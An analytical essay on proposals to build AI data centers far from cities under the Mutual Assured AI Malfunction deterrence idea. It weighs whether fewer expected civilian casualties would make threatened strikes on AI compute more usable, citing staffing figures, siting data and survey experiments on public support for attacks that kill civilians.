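# Remote Siting of AI Data Centers and the Usability of Military Threats Against Them

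## What is the proposal to build AI data centers in remote places, and what is the objection to it?

Remote siting means building large AI data centers far from population centers, so that an attack on one would harm few civilians. Several writers on AI and national security have proposed it because they think governments may one day sabotage or even bomb each other's AI projects. The objection is that civilians living near a data center give an enemy a reason not to attack it. Without them, a government could threaten a strike more comfortably and might be more willing to carry it out.

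The target in such an attack would be AI compute, meaning the chips that companies use to train and run AI models and the data centers that house and power them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda on how states could halt dangerous AI work, describes compute as the natural point of control for regulators, because advanced training takes many specialised chips and outsiders can detect them in such numbers. Enemies can detect them too. Analysts at West Point's Modern War Institute expect the largest campuses to become high-value targets. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, part of a series of attacks that Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* calls unprecedented.

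### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known case for remote siting is part of a larger proposal about deterrence. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) consider how great powers would behave as AI approached superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.) They give a state two reasons to fear a rival's project. The rival might succeed and keep control of its AI, which could let it design weapons that no other state could counter, or it might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. A state that waits is relying on its rival's restraint and competence for its survival, so Hendrycks and colleagues predict that it will not wait.

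In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems take over AI research entirely. They argue that the first state to reach this point could turn a lead of a few months into one that no rival could close.

Some analysts dispute this starting point. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney point out that China has recently been only about six months behind the United States and could probably steal an American model. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment would offer one state hegemony. If they are right, governments will have fewer occasions to consider a strike, and the location of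 a data center matters less. But Mazarr also grants that perceptions matter at least as much as reality here, so a frightened government could act on a bad forecast.

Hendrycks and colleagues call the standoff they foresee Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. It is a deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival AI project that threatens to give its owner dominance. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction, the Cold War balance in which each side could answer a nuclear attack with a devastating one of its own. Under MAIM, by contrast, a state disrupts a rival's project before it succeeds, and the prospect of losing the project is supposed to discourage the rival from starting. Such an attack is often preventive, meaning that it aims to stop a danger that may arise later, whereas a pre-emptive attack answers a danger that the attacker thinks is imminent. Writers on MAIM use both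 words, and one difficulty is that a government watching a rival's laboratory from abroad may not know whether the danger is imminent.

The proposal includes an escalation ladder. It starts with espionage, since a state has to learn what its rival is building, and rises through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centers to wider hostilities, including threats to things unrelated to AI. *Refining MAIM* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2025) explains why a ladder might help. Starting low gives the rival a chance to back down and lets the attacker find out whether anything harsher is necessary.

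Remote siting matters mainly for physical attacks. Distance from a city may greatly reduce the harm a missile strike does to bystanders, but it has little effect on the harm from a cyberattack. Hendrycks and colleagues write that some leaders might contemplate a missile strike if lesser measures failed, but they think such strikes are "likely unnecessary", which makes remote siting a precaution against an event they don't expect.

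That event may not stay remote. According to the philosophical paper *Against racing to AGI* (2025), this depends on unsettled empirical questions, above all how well large, state-backed AI projects can defend themselves against hackers and saboteurs. If they become very good at it, cyberattacks and sabotage will no longer work, and MAIM will rest on the threat of missiles alone. Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as remarkably lax, but a successful company has strong reasons to improve it, so a defender of MAIM cannot assume that cyberattacks will always suffice.

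### City avoidance

Hendrycks and colleagues include a short passage on "city avoidance" among their measures for keeping MAIM stable. They propose that states put large AI data centers in remote areas, just as Cold War governments placed missile silos far from major cities, so that an attack on a data center would not endanger a city. The passage does not address whether fewer casualties would make the attack easier to order.

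Later writers have restated the idea in stronger and weaker forms. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, describes rural data centers as places that a state could target safely, "without civilian casualties". This claim is too strong, because a remote data center still has staff, and people far away may depend on the power and digital services that a strike would interrupt. The proposal needs only the more careful claim that fewer people would die.

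Elsewhere, *Superintelligence Strategy* objects to the idea of the United States building superintelligence in a government compound in the desert, because rivals could easily observe the compound and attack it pre-emptively. This objection is compatible with recommending remote data centers, because the two positions concern different plans. A country that wants to race ahead alone needs a site its rivals cannot disable, while mutual deterrence requires each side's projects to stay within the other's reach.

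The desert passage also helps distinguish two ways remoteness might benefit an attacker. It might make a site easier to find and hit, or it might mean that a strike kills fewer civilians. The objection to remote siting concerns the second effect, and a giant data center is hard to hide even near a city.

Oscar Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the MAIM debate, sorts policies by the strategic outcome a person prefers. Someone who prefers MAIM to a unilateral American race could favor building data centers in remote places, away from critical military and civilian infrastructure, so that states could sabotage them "with less loss of life and lower escalation risk". The same person could oppose the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals could see into a project and disrupt it without using missiles. Someone who prefers that the United States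 race ahead would instead favor hardening data centers, spreading training across many sites, and committing the country to severe retaliation against anyone who interfered.

Delaney offers these lists as illustrations, without committing to either. They are useful mainly for showing that remote siting favors one side. Someone who wants American AI projects to survive any attack would see moving them to remote areas without hardening them as a missed opportunity. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, is closer to the second list. It recommends that the United States credibly commit to specific responses if a foreign state attacks its AI infrastructure, but its examples, economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences, are milder than what Delaney has in mind.

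The two lists simplify the division. Mazarr fits neither, because he wants data centers dispersed and hardened but also wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI projects. On the other side, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* mentions moving compute outside population centers as one way to make a war between the United States and China "less bad", while discussing an American national project to build superintelligence, which the agenda opposes. So a person can want remote data centers for purely humanitarian reasons, not to keep sabotage possible. The objection still applies, because an attacker's calculation does not depend on why the builder chose the site.

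### What makes a threat usable

A threat is usable to the degree that the government making it could tolerate the political, legal and military consequences of carrying it out. Suppose a government has missiles that could destroy a rival's data center. If the data center is in a suburb, the government may expect a strike to kill many civilians, set off protests at home and lose it the support of allies, and its lawyers may advise against it. Putting the data center in a remote area would reduce several of these risks and so make the threat more usable, but the rival might retaliate just as strongly.

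The usability of a threat is different from its credibility. A threat is credible to the extent that its target believes its maker would carry it out. MIRI's essay divides this into belief in the maker's capability and belief in its will, meaning its resolve to act despite the harm to itself. Usability depends on how large that harm would be. Less harm requires less resolve, so a more usable threat will often be more credible too, but not always. A state might believe a threat that would be ruinous for its maker to carry out, if it thinks the leader making it is reckless. It might also dismiss a threat that would be easy to carry out, if the government making it has bluffed before. Delaney raises this second possibility about China, whose many "final warnings" have often been followed by little action.

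Whether a threat is usable is separate from whether it is justified. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a threat of sabotage can be a "proportionate and justifiable" answer to a rival's bid for complete power. They may be right, but a government that agreed with them might still find the consequences of a strike unbearable. A government might also find it tolerable to carry out a strike that nothing could justify.

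Even if a strike became much more tolerable to order, making the threat of one more usable, it could remain unlikely. Delaney estimates a 60% chance that China would act against American AI projects forcefully enough to delay them by at least six months if it expected superintelligence in American hands to leave it nearly powerless. He thinks it about 70% likely that China would come to expect this, and 60% likely that the United States would back down after China acted. Treating the three as largely independent, he multiplies them and gets roughly 25% for the whole MAIM sequence. These are one analyst's judgments, and the 60% for Chinese action covers everything from cyberattacks to nuclear weapons, with the likelihood falling steeply as the means become more violent. The chance of a missile strike on a data center must therefore be a good deal lower.

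### The objection

With these terms in place, the objection to remote siting runs as follows.

1. Remote siting greatly lowers the expected civilian casualties of a strike on a data center, meaning the civilian deaths and injuries that a planner foresees, weighted by their likelihood.
2. Expected civilian casualties restrain governments from attacking.
3. This restraint is strong enough that removing it would change what some governments decide.
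4. Governments carry out threats more often when the threats are easier to carry out.
5. The resulting strikes escalate into wider conflict, or make the use of force against AI compute normal.

If remote siting spares civilians, and concern for civilians sometimes restrains governments when nothing else would, then remote siting makes threats against AI compute more usable. A supporter of MAIM could readily accept this, since the regime depends on threats that states can carry out. The disagreement is over whether more usable threats lead to more attacks or only to more caution, and whether an attack on a remote data center would stay limited.

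The claim that removing the restraint would change decisions is especially doubtful. A government may care a great deal about civilian deaths and still have other sufficient reasons not to bomb a nuclear-armed rival. Delaney lists several considerations that might stop China from acting: fear of American retaliation, the hope of catching up in AI, the lack of a clear line that would trigger an attack, and the present norm against striking another country's civilian AI projects. He does not list deaths at or near the data center. That omission proves little by itself, but if the considerations he does list would stop an attack anyway, the data center's location makes no difference to the decision.

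No published work appears to set out the whole objection, so it has to be assembled from several authors, some of whom were arguing about something else. Delaney links remote siting to keeping sabotage possible, but he expects remoteness to *lower* the risk of escalation, and the objection depends on the opposite. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now regard missile attacks on data centers as "beyond the pale", and that MAIM would require this attitude to change. Mazarr objects that MAIM reverses Cold War deterrence by institutionalizing first strikes, when the older balance depended on neither side being able to get away with one.

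Hendrycks and Khoja, who support MAIM, also provide material for the objection. They predict that as officials grasp what superintelligence would mean, norms should become "more accepting of efforts to disrupt it", and they welcome this change, which the objection warns against. But none of these writers tries to show that expected civilian deaths restrain governments, or that the restraint is strong enough to be decisive. The evidence for both claims has to come from how governments have used force in other settings.

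Defenders of remote siting have two main replies. First, they argue that usable threats deter because a rival takes a threat seriously when the side making it could bear to carry it out, so the strike never has to happen. Second, they argue that if deterrence fails, fewer people die when data centers are remote, and that a government should not leave its own residents in danger to shield machines.

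## How much civilian harm does remote siting remove?

The objection's first premise is that remote siting greatly lowers the civilian casualties a planner would expect from a strike. Fewer people live in ranch country than in a suburb, but a strike can also hurt people other than neighbors, so the premise needs checking.

A strike on a data center can kill people working on the site, kill people nearby if a weapon misses or a fire spreads, and indirectly harm people elsewhere by cutting off power or digital services they depend on. Moving the data center away from a city mainly reduces deaths nearby, because fewer people are there. It does almost nothing to protect workers, since a campus of a given size needs about as many staff wherever it is. It also doesn't protect people who use the data center's services. If a hospital keeps its only patient records on the servers, it would lose them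 in a strike that destroys the servers, wherever they are. Indirect harm falls only if civilians don't rely on the remote site.

### Workers on the site

Estimates of the staff at a finished AI data center range from hundreds to more than a thousand. Pitcock (2026), in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs*, says a site usually employs more than a thousand people as operations grow. (Josh Pitcock is a senior vice president at Oracle, which owns the chips in several data centers that OpenAI uses.) *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*, from the state agency Louisiana Economic Development, gives a figure of about 1,000 for Hyperion, a campus Meta is building in northeast Louisiana. Microsoft expects only "hundreds" of permanent roles at a campus of roughly two gigawatts in Pecos, Texas, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft is building a 2-gigawatt data center in Texas*.

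These figures come from organisations that promote the projects and have an interest in promising many jobs. The figures also give the number of jobs, while a planner cares how many people are in the buildings at a given hour. A campus that runs around the clock divides its staff into shifts, so a thousand jobs might mean a few hundred people by day and fewer at night.

Construction crews are much larger. The Louisiana agency expects 7,500 construction jobs when construction at Hyperion peaks, and Microsoft expects more than 6,000 at Pecos. Pitcock gives 5,000 for a site in Shackelford County, Texas, and about 4,000 each for campuses in New Mexico and Wisconsin. He also reports that more than 8,000 construction workers have worked on the campus at Abilene, Texas, but that total covers everyone since 2024, so the number there on any one day must be smaller.

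Construction crews stay after the first chips switch on, because developers open these campuses one building at a time. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), a survey of the sites in OpenAI's largest building program, estimated in April that four of Abilene's eight buildings were operating. For a year or more, a campus can be both a working AI data center and a construction site with thousands of people on it. This matters especially for preventive attacks, because the attacker may want to act before the campus is complete.

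Remoteness can even increase the number of workers at risk. In a city, electricians and welders go home at night to houses scattered over a wide area. In the countryside there may be no houses for them, so developers build temporary villages called "man camps". The Star's *AI 'man camps' offer golf, free steaks to lure workers in Texas* (2026), a Bloomberg report, describes one near Afton, Texas, that is due to house 1,500 people and would nearly double the population of its county. These camps usually move on when construction ends, but the head of a company housing workers near Hyperion thinks it may be there for 10 to 15 years.

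### People nearby, and where the data centers are

People live close to the largest AI data center now operating, which is what siting away from cities is meant to prevent. Epoch AI, which tracks these sites through satellite images and permits, ranks Elon Musk's SpaceXAI facility in Memphis, Tennessee, called Colossus 2, as the largest. Its computing hardware can draw an estimated 1,246 megawatts. The Mississippi Free Press describes a family home a few hundred yards away. The gas turbines that power the site are across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, less than two miles from that house. At least 10 schools and three daycares are within two miles of the turbines, according to a local coalition cited by Scientific American.

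Project Horizon, a campus the company Poolside has proposed in West Texas, would be at the other extreme. Hoodline's *Remote West Texas AI Fortress Swears It Won’t Drain Fort Stockton Dry* (2026) puts it on ranch land more than 25 miles from Fort Stockton. A missile could miss it by a mile and hit only scrub. Helios, the data center near the Afton workers' camp, is an operating example. Epoch AI's *Coreweave Helios* (2026) estimates its computing power at 132 megawatts, about a tenth of Colossus 2's.

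Most of the largest sites are closer to the Memphis end of this range. The table lists Epoch's estimates for the five largest operating sites, then for two rural ones.

| Data center | Computing power (megawatts) | Setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 | Memphis, with homes a few hundred yards away |
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 | A small town in Indiana |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 | A Texas city of more than 100,000 people |
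| Meta Prometheus | 676 | New Albany, Ohio, a suburb of Columbus |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | 636 | The Atlanta area |
| Helios | 132 | Ranch and farm country in West Texas |
| Meta Hyperion | 0 (2,064 projected for late 2029) | Holly Ridge, Louisiana, a town of fewer than 2,000 |

The exact ranking is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that about one estimate in five is off by more than a factor of 1.4, and in early November it still ranked New Carlisle ahead of Colossus 2. The sites' locations are more certain, and four of the five largest are in or near a sizeable city. These sites are also still growing. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) projects that the Memphis site will pass 1,500 megawatts in early 2027, so a policy that applied only to new campuses would leave some of the biggest targets among houses.

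New construction is moving to the countryside anyway. In a Pew Research Center analysis, *Most new data centers in the U.S. are coming to rural areas*, Seets and Radde (2026) found that 87% of operating American data centers are in urban areas but 67% of planned ones are in rural areas. Their count covers data centers of every kind, most of them far smaller than those in the table.

Companies are moving to remote areas for reasons unrelated to missiles. The Bloomberg report attributes the move to competition for water and power. Sierra Club's *In Rural Louisiana, Meta’s New Data Center Promises Growth* adds that companies look for big, cheap tracts of land and for utilities willing to build what a data center needs. Louisiana also rewrote its zoning laws and offered a sales tax exemption to attract Meta. A government that adopted remote siting would push companies further in a direction many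 have already chosen, so it would prevent fewer deaths than a comparison between Memphis and the desert suggests.

Rural sites are not always remote, however. Hyperion is in farming country, yet Governing reports that it is less than a mile from Holly Ridge Elementary School. OpenAI's Stargate program has one site about 70 miles from Austin and another just north of Milwaukee. Seets and Radde found that 38% of Americans live within five miles of an operating data center, and that including planned ones raises the share to only 42%. The small increase suggests that the new sites have fewer neighbors, but companies have not chosen them to avoid neighbors entirely.

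This mainly concerns American residents, because the largest known sites are in the United States. A Huawei data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### People who depend on the site

Indirect harm depends on what the computers are doing. If a campus only trains new models, its owner would lose months of work and a great deal of money in a strike, but no bank or clinic would lose a system it was using. If the campus runs the systems for hospital records, card payments and a state's benefits office, a strike would harm everyone who needed those services, wherever they lived. That harm could last until the operators restored the services from somewhere else. The Modern War Institute reports that banks and payment platforms suffered disruptions when Iran struck Amazon's data centers in the Gulf.

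The largest AI data centers don't fit neatly into either category. The Louisiana agency calls Hyperion the home of Meta's largest AI training cluster, which makes it closer to a pure training site. Colossus 2 serves SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. Epoch notes that operators may use one site to experiment on models, train them and deploy them to customers, and sometimes divide it among several users. Pitcock says AI infrastructure in general supports businesses, hospitals, schools and governments.

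The harm to a customer depends on what it can use instead. A hospital that uses a chatbot to draft letters can go back to typing them, while one that can't open its patients' records may have to turn ambulances away. If the provider keeps a working copy of the records system in another region, even the second hospital may lose access for only a few minutes. Satellite images show an attacker the cooling equipment and power lines but not these arrangements. The attacker also can't count on a training campus being used only for training, since the owner can switch many of the chips to serving customers.

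Remote siting alone therefore doesn't reduce indirect harm. The government would also have to keep training separate from services the public needs, or require backups of those services elsewhere. But companies have a reason to run both in the same place, because chips left idle between training runs earn nothing.

### Power plants beside data centers

Many of the new campuses will generate their own electricity. At least three of the seven Stargate sites will use on-site gas plants, and The Texas Tribune describes AI companies as building a "shadow grid" in Texas. The Independent reports plans for GW Ranch, an 8,000-acre campus in West Texas with no connection to the public grid.

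If a data center has a fully separate power supply, an attacker could destroy both the center and its power plant without cutting electricity to nearby towns. The effect on civilians is less clear when a utility owns the plant. Meta's agreement with Entergy Louisiana, which also serves households, will fund seven new gas plants. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) projects two generating facilities beside the campus, totaling 1,508 megawatts, by the end of 2028. If a strike destroyed Hyperion and both of these plants, the utility would lose a large supply and a very large customer at once, and the two losses might roughly cancel out. If it destroyed only the plants, Hyperion and the utility's other customers would have to share the remaining supply.

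A power plant also has its own workers, fuel and neighbors. In Memphis, the turbines are far enough from the data center that a strike on them would put a second neighborhood at risk. On a remote campus, such a strike may endanger only the staff, as long as the fuel is gas.

Reactors beside data centers would increase the potential harm to civilians. Some developers want to build them, and Meta's agreement with Entergy mentions potential nuclear development, although the one project it names would raise the output of an existing reactor elsewhere in Louisiana. A gas fire stays close to where it starts, but a strike that damaged a reactor's fuel and broke through its containment structure could release radioactive material, which the wind might carry for tens of miles. The 25 miles between Project Horizon and Fort Stockton would be ample protection from a stray missile but perhaps not from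 such a release. Distance would still help because fewer people would live downwind, but a planner would have to consider evacuations, contaminated land and the chance that a strike aimed only at the computers would hit the reactor by mistake. A remote campus with a working reactor could therefore be harder to threaten than one without. A reactor that has never run holds far less dangerous material, so this deterrent would appear only after the plant started up.

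### An illustrative calculation

A rough example shows how these kinds of harm combine. It compares the same strike on two identical campuses, one in a city and one in open country. *All the numbers are illustrative.* The staffing figures are loosely based on the reports above, and the death rates are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy to follow.

- The strike kills 10% of the people on the site and 1% of the people within a mile of it.
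- An operating campus has 400 people on site by day and 100 at night. A campus under construction has 5,000 by day and 500 at night.
- In the city, 4,000 people are within a mile by day and 6,000 at night.
- Nobody lives within a mile of the remote campus, except that during construction a workers' camp there holds 100 people by day and 1,500 at night.

For the operating city campus at night, this gives 10 deaths on the site (10% of 100) and 60 nearby (1% of 6,000), or 70 in all. The same calculation gives the other figures.

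| Time of the strike | City campus: expected deaths | Remote campus: expected deaths | Reduction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In operation, by day | 80 | 40 | 50% |
| In operation, at night | 70 | 10 | 86% |
| Under construction, by day | 540 | 501 | 7% |
| Under construction, at night | 110 | 65 | 41% |

Remote siting saves between 39 and 60 lives in every row, but the share of deaths it prevents varies widely. At a finished campus at night it prevents most of them, as the first premise requires. At a construction site at midday it prevents only a small share, because nearly all the dead are builders. The attacker chooses the hour, though, so a government that wanted to limit deaths would look at the night figures. It has less choice about whether the campus is finished, because waiting for the builders to leave might mean waiting until its rival had the AI it feared.

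The result depends heavily on the weapon's accuracy. If only 0.1% of the people nearby died, the night strike on the operating campus would kill 16 people in the city and 10 in the country, so moving the campus would save six lives. If 5% died, the strike would kill 310 people in the city and 10 in the country. Remote siting removes the most harm when weapons often miss. A government confident in its missiles' accuracy might see little difference between the two sites, even if the public saw a large one.

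The location of the camp also matters. If it were next to the fence, and its residents died at the same 10% rate as people on the site, a night strike during construction would kill 200 people at the remote campus, compared with 110 in the city. The developer could avoid this by housing the crew a few miles away.

Expected deaths also don't show the small chance of a very large death toll, which officials may fear most. If a school with 200 pupils were within a mile of the remote campus, as at Holly Ridge, the expected toll on a school day would rise by only two, but that could reflect a 1% chance of a direct hit that killed all 200 pupils. Reactors pose a similar problem. If the strike had a 1% chance of causing a release that eventually killed 2,000 people around the city campus or 200 around the remote one, it would add 20 expected deaths in the city and two in the country. Someone planning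 a strike on the remote campus would still have to accept a small chance of a disaster many times worse than the ten deaths in the table.

Losing digital services would cause the same number of deaths wherever the data center was, so the more the public depended on it, the smaller the share of deaths remote siting would prevent. If the loss caused 20 deaths, the night strike on the operating campus would kill 90 people in the city and 30 in the country, and remote siting would prevent two-thirds of the deaths instead of 86%.

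## Do expected civilian deaths stop governments from using force?

In the calculation above, moving a finished campus out of the city cut the expected toll of a night strike from 70 deaths to 10. The objection's second premise is that a difference like this would make governments more reluctant to order the deadlier strike. Voters might object to it, the leader might balk at it, or the armed forces might have rules that restrict it.

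Most of the evidence is about voters and comes from survey experiments. Researchers write a short scenario about a military attack, vary a detail such as how many civilians would die, and give each person one version at random. If people who read about more deaths support the attack less, the deaths are probably the reason.

### Public support for attacks that kill civilians

*Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh, 2013) found that the possibility of civilian deaths lowered support for using force more than any other factor it tested. In what appears to be the same experiment, Walsh asked 1,248 Americans about planned strikes on terrorist training camps in Yemen. In the basic version, drones would probably succeed and would kill no civilians. Other versions described drone strikes that would probably fail, a raid that would cause about 25 American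 military casualties, or drone strikes that would kill civilians. Support fell in all three, and most when civilians would die. Walsh had not expected people to care as much about foreign civilians as about their own troops. Because the participants were internet volunteers, the experiment is better evidence that civilian deaths reduce support than of how much they reduce it among Americans in general.

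Another experiment found a very large effect. According to Just Security's *Social Science Data on Public Reactions to Drone Strikes and Civilian Casualties*, the political scientist Sarah Kreps found that 52% of Americans approved of drone strikes on terrorists abroad. Only 27% approved when the question added that such strikes often caused civilian casualties and that the true number might be higher than reported. But a question worded this way presents an argument against the strikes just before asking for people's opinion.

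Johns and Davies, in *Civilian casualties and public support for military action*, make this criticism of earlier polls and try to avoid the problem by placing the death toll inside a longer story. One of their experiments is unusually close to the data center case. They told about 2,000 Americans and 2,600 Britons that their government was considering airstrikes on Iran's Bushehr nuclear facility, which was "in a populated area". An expert in the story expected 50, 500, 5,000 or 50,000 civilian deaths, depending on the version. People rated their support from 0 to 6. The table shows how far average support fell compared with the 50-death version.

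| Expected civilian deaths | Fall in American support | Fall in British support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 500 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 5,000 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 50,000 | 0.36 | 0.52 |

Raising the number of deaths from 50 to 50,000 lowered American support by only about a third of a point. The strike's military value had an even smaller effect. Telling people that the strikes would delay Iran's program by ten years instead of one raised support by just 0.17 points in the United States and 0.27 in Britain, and it did not make people more willing to accept deaths. Johns and Davies conclude that people who object to civilian casualties are hard to persuade.

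### Tens of deaths or thousands

Remote siting would usually change the expected number of civilian deaths by tens, and the public may hardly notice differences that small before a strike. In another of their experiments, Johns and Davies compared a story that did not mention civilian deaths with one that predicted about 100. The prediction lowered American support by 0.16 points. British support was 0.06 points lower, a difference that could easily be chance. When they asked Britons about sending troops abroad, support began to fall only once the estimate of civilian deaths passed about 100.

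People may be more sensitive to the number of civilian deaths after a strike than before it. Johns and Davies also showed Britons a newspaper-style report of a British airstrike that had killed either 10 or 100 civilians. Readers rated the strike about a third of a point less justifiable when it had killed 100. A leader who expected that reaction might prefer the remote target even if voters had shown little interest in the death toll beforehand.

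Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from a second experiment by Walsh, about a planned attack on insurgent hideouts in Pakistan. One group read that drones would carry out the attack and that only 3% of those killed in similar attacks had been civilians. Another group read about bombs dropped from high altitude, with a civilian share of 50%. On a four-point scale of disapproval, the first group averaged 2.36 and the second 3.14. Support was much higher when expected harm to civilians was lower, as the objection predicts. An attack by piloted aircraft with the same 3% share was about as popular as the drone attack, so the absence of a pilot did not explain the difference.

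Walsh then told everyone that the attack had killed civilians. People who had expected few civilian deaths became less satisfied with the plan, while the others hardly changed their minds. A government that attacked a remote data center would probably have promised that almost nobody would die. If the strike then killed a construction crew, the public might judge it more harshly than one it had expected to kill many people.

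Civilian deaths have a larger effect when people choose between two plans than when they rate one plan alone. Dill, Myers and Schubiger (2026), in *A Matter of Principle*, showed 3,360 Americans pairs of plans for rescuing a persecuted minority in an invented country. The plans differed in their chance of success, how much the minority wanted to be rescued, and how many people would die. People were 22 percentage points less likely to choose a plan expected to kill about 2,000 bystanders than one expected to kill none. When they rated the plans separately, the same difference lowered support by only a tenth of the scale. A government deciding which of two data centers to hit is choosing between plans, while one deciding whether to attack at all is doing something closer to rating a single plan. Remote siting could therefore do more to draw an attack toward a remote data center than to make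 an attack more likely.

In all these experiments, people who read that an attack would kill thousands may also imagine a bigger war or a more reckless government, and they may be objecting to that instead of the deaths. McDonald and Walsh (2020) similarly argue in *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* that experiments may overstate how much drones themselves increase support. In an experiment on data centers, people told that a strike would kill almost nobody might assume that the target was a military base.

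Public reactions to real deaths have sometimes been weaker than the experiments suggest. In 1991 American aircraft bombed the Amiriyah shelter in Baghdad and killed several hundred civilians, many of them children. Johns and Davies cite a poll in which 92% of Americans had heard of the attack, yet support for the war did not fall. In a 2015 Pew poll described in OpenGlobalRights' *No, Americans don’t support airstrikes that kill civilians*, 58% of Americans approved of drone strikes on extremists and 80% were at least somewhat concerned that the strikes endangered innocent civilians. At least 38% therefore held both views, so some people who worried about the danger to civilians still approved of the strikes.

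### When people believe their own side is in danger

The public accepts far more foreign deaths when its own soldiers' lives are at stake. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans to imagine a war with Iran in which the president could either continue a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or attack the city of Mashhad to shock Iran into surrender. According to The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, 67% preferred a conventional attack that would deliberately kill 100,000 civilians to continuing the invasion. About 56% preferred a nuclear attack with the same death toll. Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that 60% would approve of killing two million Iranian civilians. Compared with these figures, the 60 lives that remote siting might save on a typical night seem too few to determine whether a government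 uses force.

In *Kettles of Hawks*, Dill, Sagan and Valentino ran a survey experiment in the United States, Britain, France and Israel. Israelis were the most willing to use nuclear weapons or target civilians and the British were the least, with the French and Americans in between. In every country, a majority or close to it would support a nuclear attack that worked better than a conventional one, although support fell as the number of civilians killed incidentally rose. This suggests that people weigh civilian deaths against what an attack would achieve rather than treating them as an absolute bar.

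In an earlier experiment, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013, *Atomic Aversion*) asked Americans to choose between nuclear and conventional attacks on Al Qaeda. One scenario, described in Washington Monthly's *Americans Don't Think That Using Nuclear Weapons Is a Taboo* (2011), involved a nuclear laboratory in Syria. Respondents were much more willing to use nuclear weapons when the weapons were more likely to destroy the target. Those who still objected mainly feared that other countries would follow the precedent by using them against the United States or its allies. People might have the same worry about bombing data centers, and putting the data centers in the desert would not relieve it.

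Researchers disagree about whether the attacker's intentions affect public support. Dill, Sagan and Valentino found no difference between attacks aimed at civilians and attacks that killed them incidentally. But Roblin, in a dissertation described in Inkstick's *Deep Dive*, ran six experiments and found that support fell as deaths went from accidental to foreseeable to intentional. If Roblin is right, the public would be more forgiving of a missile that strayed into a suburb than of a strike on a data center surrounded by houses, where planners could hardly claim not to have foreseen the deaths.

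No published experiment appears to vary the number of civilian deaths in an attack on a data center. The closest is a small pilot described in *Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI. About half of the 42 participants imagined being president of the United States as a Chinese AI began rapidly improving itself. China planned to give this AI control of its military, and the president's advisers unanimously recommended an immediate strike "using all available capabilities". Of those who read the scenario, 38%, or about eight people, ordered the strike. The scenario gave no death toll or location for the AI, so the result doesn't show whether expected civilian deaths would have changed their decisions. It does suggest that some people would accept a very broad attack if they thought their country's survival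 was at stake.

### Leaders who gave expected deaths as their reason

Public opinion restrains a government only if its leaders heed it, and leaders may also have their own scruples. The best-known case of a leader citing expected deaths came in June 2019, after Iran shot down an unmanned American surveillance aircraft. President Donald Trump approved strikes on Iranian targets such as radars and missile batteries, then called them off. He wrote on Twitter the next day that a general had predicted 150 deaths and that this was "not proportionate to shooting down an unmanned drone".

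Taken at face value, this is strong evidence for the premise. The president had the means and a recent provocation, had already approved the operation, and said that the death toll changed his mind. The toll was also within the range that a strike on a data center might cause. But Trump spoke of 150 people without saying they were civilians, and many would presumably have been Iranian soldiers. He also weighed their deaths against an incident in which no American had died, whereas the legal rule of proportionality requires commanders to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. A government that feared losing its independence to a rival's AI would be weighing the deaths against a much greater threat.

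The casualty estimate also may not have been Trump's only reason for calling off the strikes. In his 2020 memoir, *The Room Where It Happened*, John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser at the time, writes that a White House lawyer brought Trump the figure shortly before the planned strikes. Bolton had favored the attack and thought the reversal irrational, so he is not a neutral witness. Trump had also campaigned against wars in the Middle East, and news reports described allies warning him that a war with Iran could lose him the next election. If he had become afraid of a war, he would have had good reason to say he was saving lives, because that sounds better than admitting fear.

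Trump's later actions fit either explanation. According to press reports, the United States instead carried out a cyberattack on Iranian military computers, which killed nobody and was less likely to start a war. Seven months later, Trump ordered a drone strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani near Baghdad's airport. That strike killed about ten people, far fewer than 150, but it carried an obvious risk of war, and Iran answered by firing missiles at American troops. The small toll may have made the order easier to give, but so may two recent provocations. A rocket attack had killed an American contractor, and a crowd had stormed the outer part of the American embassy in Baghdad.

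Two earlier decisions, both described in the 2004 report of the official commission on the September 11 attacks, come closer to a comparison between a city and a remote site. In December 1998, American intelligence placed Osama bin Laden in a residence in the Afghan city of Kandahar, and officials considered firing cruise missiles at it. General Anthony Zinni, who commanded American forces in the region, predicted well over 200 casualties and damage to a nearby mosque, while an intelligence officer at the Pentagon expected about half as much harm. Officials decided against the strike, partly because of the expected casualties and partly because they doubted the intelligence.

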